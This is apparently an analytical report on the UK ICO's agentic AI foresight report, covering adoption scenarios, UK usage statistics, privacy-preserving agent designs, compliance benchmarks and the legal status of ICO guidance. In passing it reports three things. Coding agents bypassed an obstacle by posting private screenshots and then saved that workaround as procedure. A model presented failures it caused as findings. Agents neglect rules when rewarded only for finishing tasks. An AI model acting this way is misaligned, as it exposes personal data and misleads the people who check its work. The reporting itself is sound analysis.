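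Adoption determines how often the regulator has to deal with agents. The ICO points out that some technologies never spread widely, because they are insecure, few people want them or nobody finds a way to make money from them. The ICO's *Annex II* reports that start-ups working on agents raised about $2.8 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2025, but also that the research firm Gartner predicted organisations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027 because of unclear value and poor risk controls.

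The report calls the result a "four-by-four" grid, but it is two-by-two:

| | Few people use agents | Many people use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agents | Scenario one: scarce, simple agents | Scenario two: just good enough to be everywhere |
| Strong agents | Scenario three: agents in waiting | Scenario four: ubiquitous agents |

### What goes wrong in each scenario

In *scarce, simple agents*, the technology disappoints and most organisations do not adopt it. People check what agents produce and approve their access to tools. Few agents connect to one another, so a failure rarely spreads. Harm comes mainly from the few organisations that give an agent a job it cannot do. For example, a lettings company might use an agent to check prospective tenants, and the agent might attach another person's debt to an applicant's record. The ICO would learn of such cases through complaints and data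 breach reports, in manageable numbers.

In *Just good enough to be everywhere*, the same weak agents have spread to banking portals, shopping apps and government services, either because suppliers marketed them aggressively or because users decided they were good enough. If hundreds of lettings companies use them, they wrongly attribute debts to thousands of applicants, and correcting agents' mistakes becomes a routine part of life. Proper supervision is expensive, so careless users skip it. Some "agents" turn out to be low-paid workers, which would mean that strangers were reading the files. The ICO expects many calls for it to intervene and a steady stream of familiar complaints.

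In *agents in waiting*, agents work well and organisations can control them, but cost, public distrust or a lack of liability rules keeps most people from using them. The users are mostly specialists with custom-built systems. Failures are rare and attract a lot of publicity. The harm comes from misuse. For example, a tenant-screening firm could have its agent compile an accurate history of an applicant's illnesses, friendships and quarrels with landlords. The ICO would have few cases, but each would be complex and different. Even pilot projects could be risky, because they may use highly sensitive data while their developers concentrate on proving that the idea works.

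With *ubiquitous agents*, any landlord could request the same history using a one-sentence prompt. People with no training could also build their own systems for processing personal data. The ICO expects agents to cause harm while "working as intended", and expects investigations to be both routine and highly complex. Agents would still make mistakes. One that errs once in 1,000 tasks would make 1,000 mistakes in a million, and these would be hard to find among so much activity.

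Weak agents therefore harm people mainly through error, and strong agents mainly through intrusion. A regulator that prepared only for invented facts would be ready for only two of the four scenarios, because the two harms call for different legal protections. Priya can have a false debt corrected, and a better model would be less likely to record it in the first place. If everything in her file is true, she has nothing to correct and would have to rely on fairness, purpose limitation and data minimisation. A better model would make that intrusion worse.

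The contrast is one of emphasis, because a single act can be both an error and an intrusion, as when a weak agent sends a medical record to the wrong person.

### Weaknesses of the grid

The ICO uses "capability" to cover autonomy, reliability, efficacy and several other qualities. It accepts that these may not improve together, and that agents might become much faster without becoming more reliable. A model can also lead in one technical skill and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had the higher overall score on an index of many tests and set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

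A more serious problem for data protection is that the scenarios bundle control with capability. The ICO assumes that the highly capable agents in its scenarios come with better ways to manage them, because organisations want reliable technology. The grid therefore has no place for agents that are powerful but poorly controlled, such as the coding agents that posted private screenshots on GitHub. Their ability to get around an obstacle caused the leak.

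The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for policymakers across government, avoids this by separating security from capability. It treats whether AI will remain controllable, how fast it will improve, access to models, adoption, job losses and international cooperation as separate uncertainties. This makes the exercise more complex. An earlier version with five uncertainties produced 32 combinations of extremes, which the office and its experts had to cut to five scenarios. The ICO's grid is easier to use in a meeting, but adding a separate variable for controllability would have given it only eight cells.

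Capability and adoption are also less independent than the ICO's method requires, since people are more likely to use agents that work. The ICO therefore has to explain scenario two by marketing, and scenario three by cost or distrust. These explanations are realistic, so both scenarios are plausible, but scenario two may not last. The ICO expects suppliers in that future to train better models on the requests and outputs of the weak agents, which would move that future towards scenario four.

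Market diversity would have been a useful third variable, because what Tom's friends tell their assistants is easier to combine when one company supplies all the assistants. Dominant suppliers appear only in scenario four, although they could also emerge in scenario two.

A single scenario does not have to describe the whole country, because the ICO assumes that agents will spread unevenly across sectors. The Government Office for Science goes further, saying that its own scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so the future may mix them or move from one to another.

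### The technical forecasts after eleven months

The people the ICO interviewed found it hard to see more than two years ahead, according to its *Introduction*. Most expected agents to be used for more purposes in more sectors and to rely more on profiling, which might include learning how a user prefers to study.

The ICO adds that agents may start to improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts or learning from information they find. By September 2026, agents at one software vendor had done a modest version of this by saving the screenshot workaround as a standard procedure. This shows that agents can also pass on bad practices.

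Neuro-symbolic AI is a more distant possibility. It combines networks that learn from examples with explicit symbols for objects and actions. No commercial system used it when the ICO wrote its report. The ICO says this research aims partly at greater transparency, but worries that the reasons for such agents' decisions would be unclear. It also expects the agents to need more information about their surroundings, so even if they were more accurate, they might be harder to reconcile with data minimisation.

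Progress in language models has so far continued, despite the suggestion that it might slow or stop. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. A 50% success rate is, however, a low standard for an agent that handles personal data.

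Other kinds of work show the same trend from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects when the index was released. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents have also become better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI suggests using GPT-6 Astra for jobs such as filling in forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar, all of which involve personal data.

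Yet agents had not reached the reliability the ICO imagined at the high end. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded them by the standard it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those needing judgement. Epoch had already handed part of its basic chart-making to AI.

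Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round of tests in November. None of six models met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. One research group's work cannot represent every office, but these tests reflect real jobs better than most. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

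The remaining mistakes are also changing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models' weak spots are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. In Epoch's October tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a limit set too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A lettings agent that reasoned this way might treat a missing bank statement as a sign that Priya was hiding something, which staff would find harder to spot than a made-up debt. The hidden mistakes of scenario four may therefore appear before agents are everywhere.

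### What UK figures show about adoption

The ICO had seen few large deployments of agents when it wrote the report. UK statistics cannot show how far this has changed, because most measure AI in general. The clearest official figure on agents comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a survey of 3,500 businesses for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those, or about 1% of all businesses, used agentic AI. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, so the figure is too old to describe late 2026.

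Two newer surveys give indirect evidence. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks businesses about their use of AI, and DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covers businesses that handle digital data.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with ten or more staff that use AI (ONS) | June 2026 | 35%, up from about 12% in late 2023 |
| AI users in that group that use it extensively (ONS) | June 2026 | 10% |
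| AI users whose tools are integrated into their existing systems (*UK Business Data Survey 2026*) | October 2025 to January 2026 | 21%, and 57% among large businesses |
| AI users that make automated decisions (*UK Business Data Survey 2026*) | October 2025 to January 2026 | 5% |

Integration is the most useful of these measures, because an agent needs a connection to an organisation's systems before it can do much. The measure doesn't give a firm limit on the use of agents, though, because an AI feature in a word processor counts as integrated and an agent in a web browser might not. The 5% figure for automated decisions is probably too low. Most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment study appeared to be making such decisions without realising it, and would presumably have answered "no".

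Businesses may also be unaware of some of their staff's AI use. The ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education. The figure for businesses was 35%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is consistent with staff using tools their employers have not approved. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology at each business and acknowledges that its survey cannot capture unapproved use.

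There is less evidence about consumers. techUK (2026) reports that speakers at a July event discussed a wide gap between using AI and trusting it to act. More than half of UK consumers had turned to AI for some kind of financial advice, but only about 2% were comfortable with AI making fully autonomous decisions for them. Comfort is a poor guide to future behaviour, since people often get used to a technology once it is convenient. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* forecasts that agents could mark a "step change" in how people use AI.

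### Different sectors, different scenarios

Estimates of AI use in finance depend heavily on what surveys ask. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* quotes one survey in which 21% of finance and property firms used AI, and another, by the financial regulators, in which around 75% of financial firms did. Worldwide, 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). The underlying study, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office. Experiments there can still involve customers' records, but they are very different from letting an agent refuse loans.

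Retailers have moved more slowly. Only 15.7% of wholesale and retail businesses used any AI in June 2026, compared with 58.3% in information and communication, according to ONS data reported in IADS's *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors*.

The table matches sectors to the scenario that each most resembled in December 2026. The matches are judgements based on incomplete evidence.

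| Sector | Closest scenario | Reason | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Ubiquitous agents | Agents are strong at coding, and their leaks reached 343 organisations | How many agents can open real customers' records |
| Recruitment | Just good enough to be everywhere | Tools reject applicants with little human review | How many of these tools are agents |
| Finance | Agents in waiting | Many firms experiment, mostly in internal work | How many agents affect individual customers |
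| Government services | Agents in waiting | Pilots and prototypes, with no national launch | How agents perform with real personal records |
| Retail | Scarce, simple agents | Few firms use AI, and few shopping agents pay | How many purchases agents make |
| Health and care | Unclear | 46% of businesses handling digital data use AI | Any recent count of agents |

Software development fits the scenarios poorly because its best-documented harm came from a mistake rather than from an agent working as intended. This again reflects the scenarios' lack of a variable for control. Recruitment may need the ICO's attention soonest, since weak review already affects many people there. Health is the most worrying gap in the data because its records are so sensitive and DSIT's 2025 survey did not target the sector.

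The ICO says it will need to track how fast agents spread and in which sectors. The ONS survey could help, but the types of AI it reports, such as language models and image processing, do not include agents. Asking businesses whether they let AI act without approval, and on whose data, would reveal more about these scenarios than another estimate of how many businesses use AI.

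## Agents and tests meant to protect personal data

The ICO lists innovations it would like to see, which are meant to help bring about the scenarios with highly capable agents. None of these products is compulsory, but every agent that handles personal data must already comply with the law.

### Plans that comply with the law

The ICO wants agents whose plans and proposed solutions comply with data protection law, and ways to embed legal duties in agentic AI "at a fundamental level". The simplest method is to put the law in the agent's instructions. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made almost no difference to how often the agent acted lawfully.

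Checking each step from outside the model is more promising. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. A person first lists the agent's purposes, the data each purpose needs and the purpose each tool serves. The monitor then labels every step and blocks or trims any that breaks its rules on consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation or erasure. If Maya's retailer used it, the agent could not rely on a message as proof that she had agreed to marketing, because the monitor accepts consent only from the retailer's own consent records.

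With perfect labels, the monitor stopped every breach by four test agents. It let through up to 12% of breaches when the labelling software missed 10% of the data categories, and up to 60% when the software missed half. The weak point is therefore recognising personal data in ordinary language. The monitor also covers only four principles, so it cannot check whether a plan is fair.

### Controls in three layers

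The ICO's layered controls would work best if the supplier, the organisation and the user could each narrow the agent's access but never widen it. The agent may then use only the data that all three layers allow:

permitted data = supplier's list ∩ organisation's list ∩ user's list

Suppose a supplier lets a shopping agent use addresses, past orders and messages. If the retailer then blocks access to messages and Maya blocks access to past orders, the agent can use only her address.

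*ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that plugs into three major agent frameworks and removes unnecessary personal data from an agent's requests to its tools. But instructions in one layer of a product can work against safeguards in another. In Lichkovski and colleagues' test, for example, the operator told the agent to be as comprehensive as possible and not to ask for permission. Safeguards within one product also do little once data reaches another company's agent. The ICO wants research on private communication between agents, and on ways to find out what went wrong and put it right.

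### Agents that read privacy notices

The ICO would like an agent that compares websites' privacy policies and cookie notices with its user's preferences. It cites a March 2024 Savanta survey of 2,316 UK adults, in which two in five never read cookie policies or settings and 46% accepted cookies to get rid of the notice quickly.

The agent would need to know what its user wants, because preferences differ. In the same survey, 56% preferred to share less information and see less relevant advertising, while 25% preferred the opposite. A browser setting could do part of the agent's job without AI. The Behavioural Insights Team studied this option in *Evaluating browser based cookie settings* and also found that people's comfort with sharing data varied.

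Refusing cookies is easier for an agent than accepting them. The ICO (2025) reported in December that over 95% of the UK's top 1,000 websites had met its cookie checks when tested, so a refusal should usually work. By law, consent must be specific and informed, and a general instruction that Maya gave her agent months ago may be neither. On "consent or pay" sites, Maya would have to pay if she refused personalised advertising. In research for the ICO in 2025, 42% of people were not entirely sure what these options meant. An agent could explain them but should leave the choice to Maya.

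*You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) tested a browser extension that summarises a privacy policy and answers questions about it. The extension made users more aware of privacy, but they had difficulty trusting it. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) concluded that language models could not yet be an authoritative way to understand policies. Newer models probably understand policies better, but no model can tell from the policy alone whether a company follows it.

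### Three loan offers on one device

A local agent would keep personal data on its user's device and report only its finding. In the ICO's example, the agent considers several contract offers and picks one without giving the potential providers any personal information.

Suppose Maya wants to borrow £1,200, and her agent downloads the fixed offers that three lenders have published. Her bank account shows that she can spare £120 a month. Her calendar shows an operation, after which she expects three months on reduced pay, when she can spare only £75 a month.

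| Offer | Monthly payment | Months | Total | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £105 | 12 | £1,260 | Not on reduced pay |
| B | £205 | 6 | £1,230 | No |
| C | £72 | 18 | £1,296 | Yes |

The agent chooses C, although it costs £36 more than A, and tells only lender C.

Lenders A and B learn almost nothing, except perhaps the internet address that downloaded their offers. If the agent had asked them for quotes, they would also know that someone wanted £1,200 and went elsewhere. Lender C learns that Maya chose lower payments over a lower total, and may guess that she is short of money. One choice among three offers conveys at most about 1.6 bits (log₂3), far too little to reveal a bank statement. But if a lender kept changing the offers, 20 rounds would allow about 3.5 billion (3^20) different sequences of answers, so the agent should limit the number of rounds.

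Lender C cannot lawfully lend on the choice alone. UK lenders must check a borrower's identity to prevent money laundering, and must reasonably assess whether the borrower can afford the loan. For identity checks, Kahani and colleagues' model of a bank's agent uses an address, date of birth, email address and government ID, and relies on legal obligation instead of consent. Lender C also needs an account to pay the money into, and probably evidence of Maya's income and debts. It may ask whether she expects her income to fall, and she would have to answer truthfully, but it does not need her calendar or the details of her operation. The benefit of the local agent is that only one lender, instead of three, receives this file.

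Personalised interest rates are harder to compare privately, because lenders usually set them after seeing an applicant's credit record. A lender could send its pricing formula to Maya's device, but competitors might copy it, and the lender would have to trust the income figure she entered. Her bank could digitally sign that figure, and secure hardware could prove that the device had run the right program. The ICO accepts that local agents would need such privacy-enhancing technologies.

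A model small enough to run on a phone may be too weak for the task. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a small local model and a powerful remote one. The remote model receives only labels such as BALANCE and RENT, and sends the device an instruction, for example to subtract one from the other.

On a test of airline customer service, the small model alone completed 49% of tasks, and the remote model alone, with no privacy protection, completed 89%. The combined system completed 64% under the strictest privacy setting, but about 16% of the private details still reached the remote model. The labels can also reveal information, since RENT shows that the user is probably a tenant. The "on-device" model ran on a data-centre chip, so the test does not show how well it would run on a phone.

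The medical system in *PrivMeSA* (2026) did better. Its local agent, which consulted remote specialists, sent a personal detail in 0.9% of cases. No patient could be narrowed down to ten or fewer people in the patient registry, whereas 92% could be under an earlier method of consulting remote models.

### The access that a privacy agent needs

These agents need access to a lot of personal data before they can protect any of it. A cookie agent sees every site Maya visits, and her loan agent read her bank account and calendar. A company that ran privacy agents on its own servers could collect more data about its users than the websites the agents protect them from.

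The best reply is that an agent can read data without anyone else receiving it. Privacy policies are public, so a service could assess thousands of them once and publish the results. Maya's device could download the whole list and compare it with her preferences, so the service would never learn which sites she visits. The loan agent could have read-only access for one session, permission to send one short message, and no memory afterwards. If it needed a remote model, it could follow the rule in *Need to Know* (2026), under which a local model passes on a detail only if the remote model needs it for the task.

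This reply works well for cookies but less well for loans, because the agent still has to read Maya's accounts, and a malicious offer document could be written to mislead it. But going without the agent also has risks, since she might send her bank statements to all three lenders.

### Requests for information

Freedom of information (FOI) law lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. The ICO suggests that agents could sort both FOI requests and people's requests for their own data, find the relevant records, and track deadlines. In Priya's case, an agent might find the notes about "applicant 4471" that a search for her name would miss.

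Freedom of information (FOI) requests are rising, partly because of AI. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, reports record numbers of requests to government departments and agencies. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, AI could also help authorities draft replies and improve redaction, the removal of information they should not release. But the AI prompts and answers that staff generate at work are also subject to FOI requests.

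The IT supplier SCC is piloting an agent for NHS trusts that deals with requesters and processes their requests. SCC's *Demonstration of the Freedom of Information AI Bot webinar* uses invented data, so it can show how the product works but not how accurate it is on real records.

Most authorities may not be ready for such a product. Chen (2025) sent FOI requests to 44 of them for *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*. Only one was actively using AI for redaction, and half said they held no redaction policy, so an agent would have none to apply. Chen also cites mixed results on accuracy. One system reportedly found 98% of sensitive items, but automated tools found only 67% in a study of real clinical settings. At that lower rate, a tool would miss about ten of the 30 sensitive names in a document, so someone must check it before release.

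### An assistant for the data protection officer

An agent that assists a DPO could combine several ideas from the ICO's innovation list, though the list has no separate entry for one. It could keep a register of the agents that staff use, draft DPIAs and read activity logs. It could also run an audit tool such as *AgentRaft* (2026), which looks for agents that send more data than their tasks need.

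Drafting DPIAs is the best-tested of these jobs, and the results support using AI only for a first draft. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) asked five models to write DPIAs several times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 for consistency between its drafts with little context and 0.77 with detailed context. A small Qwen model scored at least 0.90, but consistent drafts can all omit the same section. On average, the models described the measures for complying with the law less than half the time. Some also left out the risks that would remain, or who the controllers and processors were.

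A data protection officer (DPO) could catch missing sections with a checklist, but independence is harder to protect. If the managers who want a new project also configure the agent that assesses it, the DPO may receive a reassuring summary and never see the problem.

### Two targets for a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. The ICO wants benchmarks that measure whether an agentic system itself complies with data protection law, and whether the actions it takes or recommends comply. The test of the system itself includes how the organisation set it up, what information it was trained on and what personal data it processes. A lettings company's agent could behave well in 100 trial tasks and still fail this test because the company had connected it to every applicant's medical letters. An agent with excellent documentation could still fail the test of its actions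 if it emailed an applicant's file to a stranger.

*GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) comes closer to the first target, because it tests whether AI and other tools can find GDPR violations in the code of phone apps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) addresses the second target. It argues that a test must follow the whole process, because agents rewarded only for finishing tasks learn to neglect the rules.

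Researchers have tried several ways to score legal compliance. Lichkovski and colleagues gave agents ordinary requests and compared the agents' tool calls with a list of unlawful settings. Hu, Jing and colleagues (*Safety Compliance*, 2025) asked models whether the conduct in written cases was permitted or prohibited. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (*Code-as-Auditor*, 2026) used GPT-5 to turn laws into code, which a small model then applied to cases. They reported an F1 score out of 100, which falls when a system misses violations or reports false ones.

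| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues | 600 requests in six areas of EU law, seven models | Lawful in 38% to 55% of runs |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,012 GDPR cases written by an AI model, half kept for testing | General models 64% to 66% correct, a specially trained model 77%; guessing would give 50% |
| Kim and colleagues | Court cases, privacy policies and invented examples | F1 of 61 on the GDPR and 91 on the EU AI Act |

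The first two tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and Kim and colleagues applied their code with a small, older model. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The tests' findings about how to score compliance with the law will stay relevant for longer.

### Whether a legal standard can be scored

Data protection law uses many words, such as "necessary" and "fair", whose meaning depends on the circumstances. A benchmark needs a fixed answer key, so the people who build it must decide what these words mean in each case.

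Lichkovski and colleagues' scoring key is stricter than the law. In one task, an insurer's agent summarises a crash from dash-cam footage, including relevant sounds. The agent loses marks if it detects voices or puts personal data in an accident report. A real insurer might justify both by its contract or its legitimate interests. The key omits such justifications, as the researchers acknowledge, so the scores measure an agent's restraint more than its compliance with the law.

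A different weakness of Hu and colleagues' answer key is that nobody checked every answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the cases and their intended answers, but it got only 64% right when it judged the cases itself, so either the cases are hard or some of the answers are wrong. Three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 GDPR cases and rated them highly for how well they matched the law.

Turning the law into code makes its application more consistent. In one case under South Korean law, an organisation had to report a data breach "without delay". It told people soon after it received the results of an investigation, but the police had reported the breach four months earlier. GPT-5 misjudged the case, while Kim and colleagues' system counted the delay from the right moment. The researchers' checks confirm that the code is well formed, but not that it preserves the meaning of the law.

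Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR and used it to check violations that their test had identified. Its judgements matched the test's in 100% of erasure cases, 99% of data minimisation cases and 91% of purpose limitation cases, but only 71% of consent cases. Minimisation looks easy to score here because a person had already answered the hard legal question of which data each purpose needed. The agreement is less convincing because the same small model also ran the agents.

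Labels vary without such a list. When GPT-4o and Claude labelled 35 tool calls for *ToolMinimize*, both marked more data as sensitive than the researchers had, and their labels also differed from each other.

A benchmark can therefore score whether an agent follows an agreed reading of the law. Clear rules, such as not disclosing someone's data after a valid erasure, suit pass-or-fail scoring. For disputed cases, several data protection lawyers could answer independently, and the benchmark could include their level of agreement. It could also reward an agent for asking a person. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) already counts a high-risk step as a violation if the agent takes it without the confirmation a reasonable professional would have sought.

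The UK would need its own set of correct answers for these tests, because they use EU or other foreign law, and the UK's rules on automated decisions now differ from the EU's. A good score could support a data protection impact assessment, but it would not bind the regulator or a court.

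## The report's legal weight and the ICO's later steps

The ICO's January report does not bind courts. In its *Next steps* chapter, the ICO tells readers not to treat the report as guidance or as an explanation of its "regulatory expectations on agentic AI". The report is a foresight exercise about opportunities and risks that the ICO calls speculative. It is easy to confuse with the ICO's guidance, codes of practice and enforcement decisions, which have different legal effects.

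### What each kind of document can do

Suppose Priya, who lost a flat because of another woman's debt, complains that the lettings company let its agent search the whole web.

| What the ICO issues | Purpose | Effect on Priya's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight report | To anticipate a technology and start a discussion | It shows that the ICO had publicly described the risk, but it sets no standard for the company to breach |
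| Guidance | To explain how the ICO reads the law and what it considers good practice | The company can depart from the good practice but not from the law |
| Statutory code of practice | To give practical guidance in a form that courts must consider | A court must take relevant provisions into account, but ignoring the code is not in itself unlawful |
| Enforcement notice or fine | To deal with a breach by a particular organisation | The company must comply or appeal |

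Descriptions of a statutory code's legal force seem to conflict. Ian Murray, then minister for digital government and data, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that ICO codes are "authoritative, non-binding guidance", according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) calls a code "a materially different order of obligation" from non-binding guidance.

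Both descriptions are defensible under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (*PART 5 The Information Commissioner*, 2018). Failing to follow a code does not by itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings, but a code is admissible as evidence, and a court must take into account any provision that seems relevant. The *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* confirms that codes required by ministers, including the planned one on AI, will have the same effect. The lettings company could therefore ignore a recommendation in the code and still win if it had complied with the law in another way, but it would probably have to explain its choice.

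A court must consider a provision of the code only when deciding a question about a time when that provision was in force. If the code takes effect in 2027, Priya could not insist that a court consider it when judging a refusal from December 2026.

The ICO can already fine a company for breaking the UK GDPR, with or without a code. After giving notice that it intends to fine a company, the ICO has six months to issue the final penalty notice. The DUAA lets it take longer if needed, as long as it issues the notice as soon as reasonably practicable. If it decides against a fine, it must now say so in writing. The DUAA also requires controllers to have a complaints process and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. This duty is more useful to Priya than anything in the January report because it gives her a way to press the company directly.

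### How readers have interpreted the report

The ICO tells people not to read the report as guidance, so the report cannot mandate anything. The law firm Freeths nevertheless wrote that the ICO "mandates" tiers of human oversight. The report's chapters contain no such tiers. They describe controls that many agents under development offer, such as spending limits and requests for permission.

Other law firms were more careful. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* stresses that the report is only early-stage thinking. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the ICO's "early thoughts", and Inside Privacy describes it as the ICO's "early views".

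Much of the report restates duties that already apply, so it would be just as wrong to dismiss the whole report because it is not guidance. For example, the ICO writes that agentic systems "must never take actions that break the law". The law firm Stevens & Bolton draws three lessons from the report: have clear purposes, process only the information a task needs, and make suitable arrangements for accountability. All three follow from the UK GDPR's principles and would still apply if the ICO withdrew the report.

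Readers therefore have to assess each of the report's statements separately. The ICO is stating the law when it writes that an organisation needs a clear purpose for the data its agent uses. It is suggesting one way to comply when it writes that organisations "could consider" limiting an agent's ability to infer special category data. It is making a forecast when it writes that agents might one day haggle with retailers. A compliance manager who puts all three on the same checklist will waste effort on the forecast and may treat the legal requirement as optional.

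Stevens & Bolton also points out that neither the DUAA nor the EU AI Act expressly addresses agentic AI. Partly for this reason, lawyers have examined the ICO's report closely even though it is exploratory. Organisations wanted advice about agents, and the ICO had published little else on the subject.

### The January promises

The ICO ended the report with a series of commitments. Most were to talk, consult or cooperate, which the ICO could do without settling any of the hard legal questions.

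| Commitment in January 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hold workshops with industry on what agents can do, who uses them and how organisations reduce the risks | A written call for evidence on similar questions ran from 8 October to 20 November |
| Consult the public on updated ADM and profiling guidance during 2026 | The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May, and the final guidance was still to come in mid-November |
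| Develop a statutory code on AI and ADM | The ICO has had a legal duty to write the code since 12 May |
| Contribute to a public document on agents from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) | The DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March |
| Continue discussions with regulators abroad, after raising agents in a G7 working group in 2025 | The ICO set no deadline or output to measure this by |
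| Help innovators through its Regulatory Sandbox | The ICO plans a streamlined version |

A written call for evidence can reach more organisations than a workshop, but a workshop lets the ICO question a developer about an unclear answer.

The DRCF consists of the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. Its work matters for cases such as Maya's washing machine, where one purchase can raise questions about personal data, consumer rights and credit. In October 2025 it launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which advises businesses across the four regulators' areas and took agentic AI as its first topic. The hub is also meant to find and resolve conflicts between the regulators' rules. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the forum's March paper set out five levels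 of autonomy, and all four regulators agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply to agents.

Through its free Regulatory Sandbox, the ICO works with organisations developing innovative products in the public interest. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Artificial intelligence* describes the plan for a simpler version. By November the ICO had concluded that a sandbox with its own legislative basis was feasible, according to a headline in Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

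### The timetable for guidance and the code

The ICO has repeatedly missed its expected dates for guidance on automated decisions. It had promised to start consulting by the end of 2025 but postponed this to "Winter 2025/2026", as Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* noted in February. The consultation opened on 31 March. In August, Arnold & Porter still understood that the final guidance would appear that summer, but the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gave the date as winter 2026.

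The code has moved more slowly. In January the law firm Slaughter and May expected it during 2026. A month later the firm said the ICO was working on the code but the timing was unclear, partly because ministers first had to make regulations requiring the ICO to write it. Ministers laid those regulations before Parliament in April, and they came into force on 12 May. Arnold & Porter does not expect the code itself to take effect until 2027. Before then, a panel of experts must consider a draft, the ICO must publish an impact assessment, and the code must go through Parliament.

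The regulations require the code to cover the use of personal data in automated decision-making and in developing and using AI, and to include guidance on children's data. They define automated decision-making by reference to the new UK GDPR safeguards but do not define AI. Murray explained that AI has no single agreed definition, and that this leaves the ICO free to address whatever issues it sees fit. The ICO can therefore include agents that use AI to process personal data but make no significant decisions about people, such as one that orders groceries. The code will not cover the intelligence services, and the expert panel cannot consider national security.

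Burges Salmon predicts that the code will "set the standard against which organisations will be judged". This fairly describes the code's likely influence but slightly overstates its legal force, because under section 127 an organisation can depart from the code and still comply with the UK GDPR.

The ICO has also promised guidance specifically on agents. In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary asked it for a plan to enable safe innovation in AI. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May that its work for 2026/27 would include the code, "dedicated guidance on agentic AI" and help for consumers as AI becomes more personalised. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the plan, set out in a letter from the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, also includes help for public bodies and other organisations that buy AI tools.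 But the ICO's list of guidance in development from about July had no entry for agentic AI.

Organisations can know who is responsible before these documents appear. Arnold & Porter says the ADM duties fall on the controller that uses a tool to make decisions about people, even if it bought the tool from someone else. They also apply to companies with no UK presence that offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour. The firm advises businesses to list the AI tools they use, including bought ones, review their DPIAs and check their suppliers' contracts. It sells this kind of advice, but the first two steps would help the lettings company meet duties it already has.

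### The developers' commitments of 8 October

On 8 October 2026 the ICO published a report on foundation models, named ten developers that had agreed to change their practices, disclosed its enquiries about agents and opened the call for evidence. The commitments in the report concern how developers train and explain their models, while the call for evidence was a separate document about agents. News reports sometimes confused these announcements. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), for example, described the report as one on data privacy in agentic AI.

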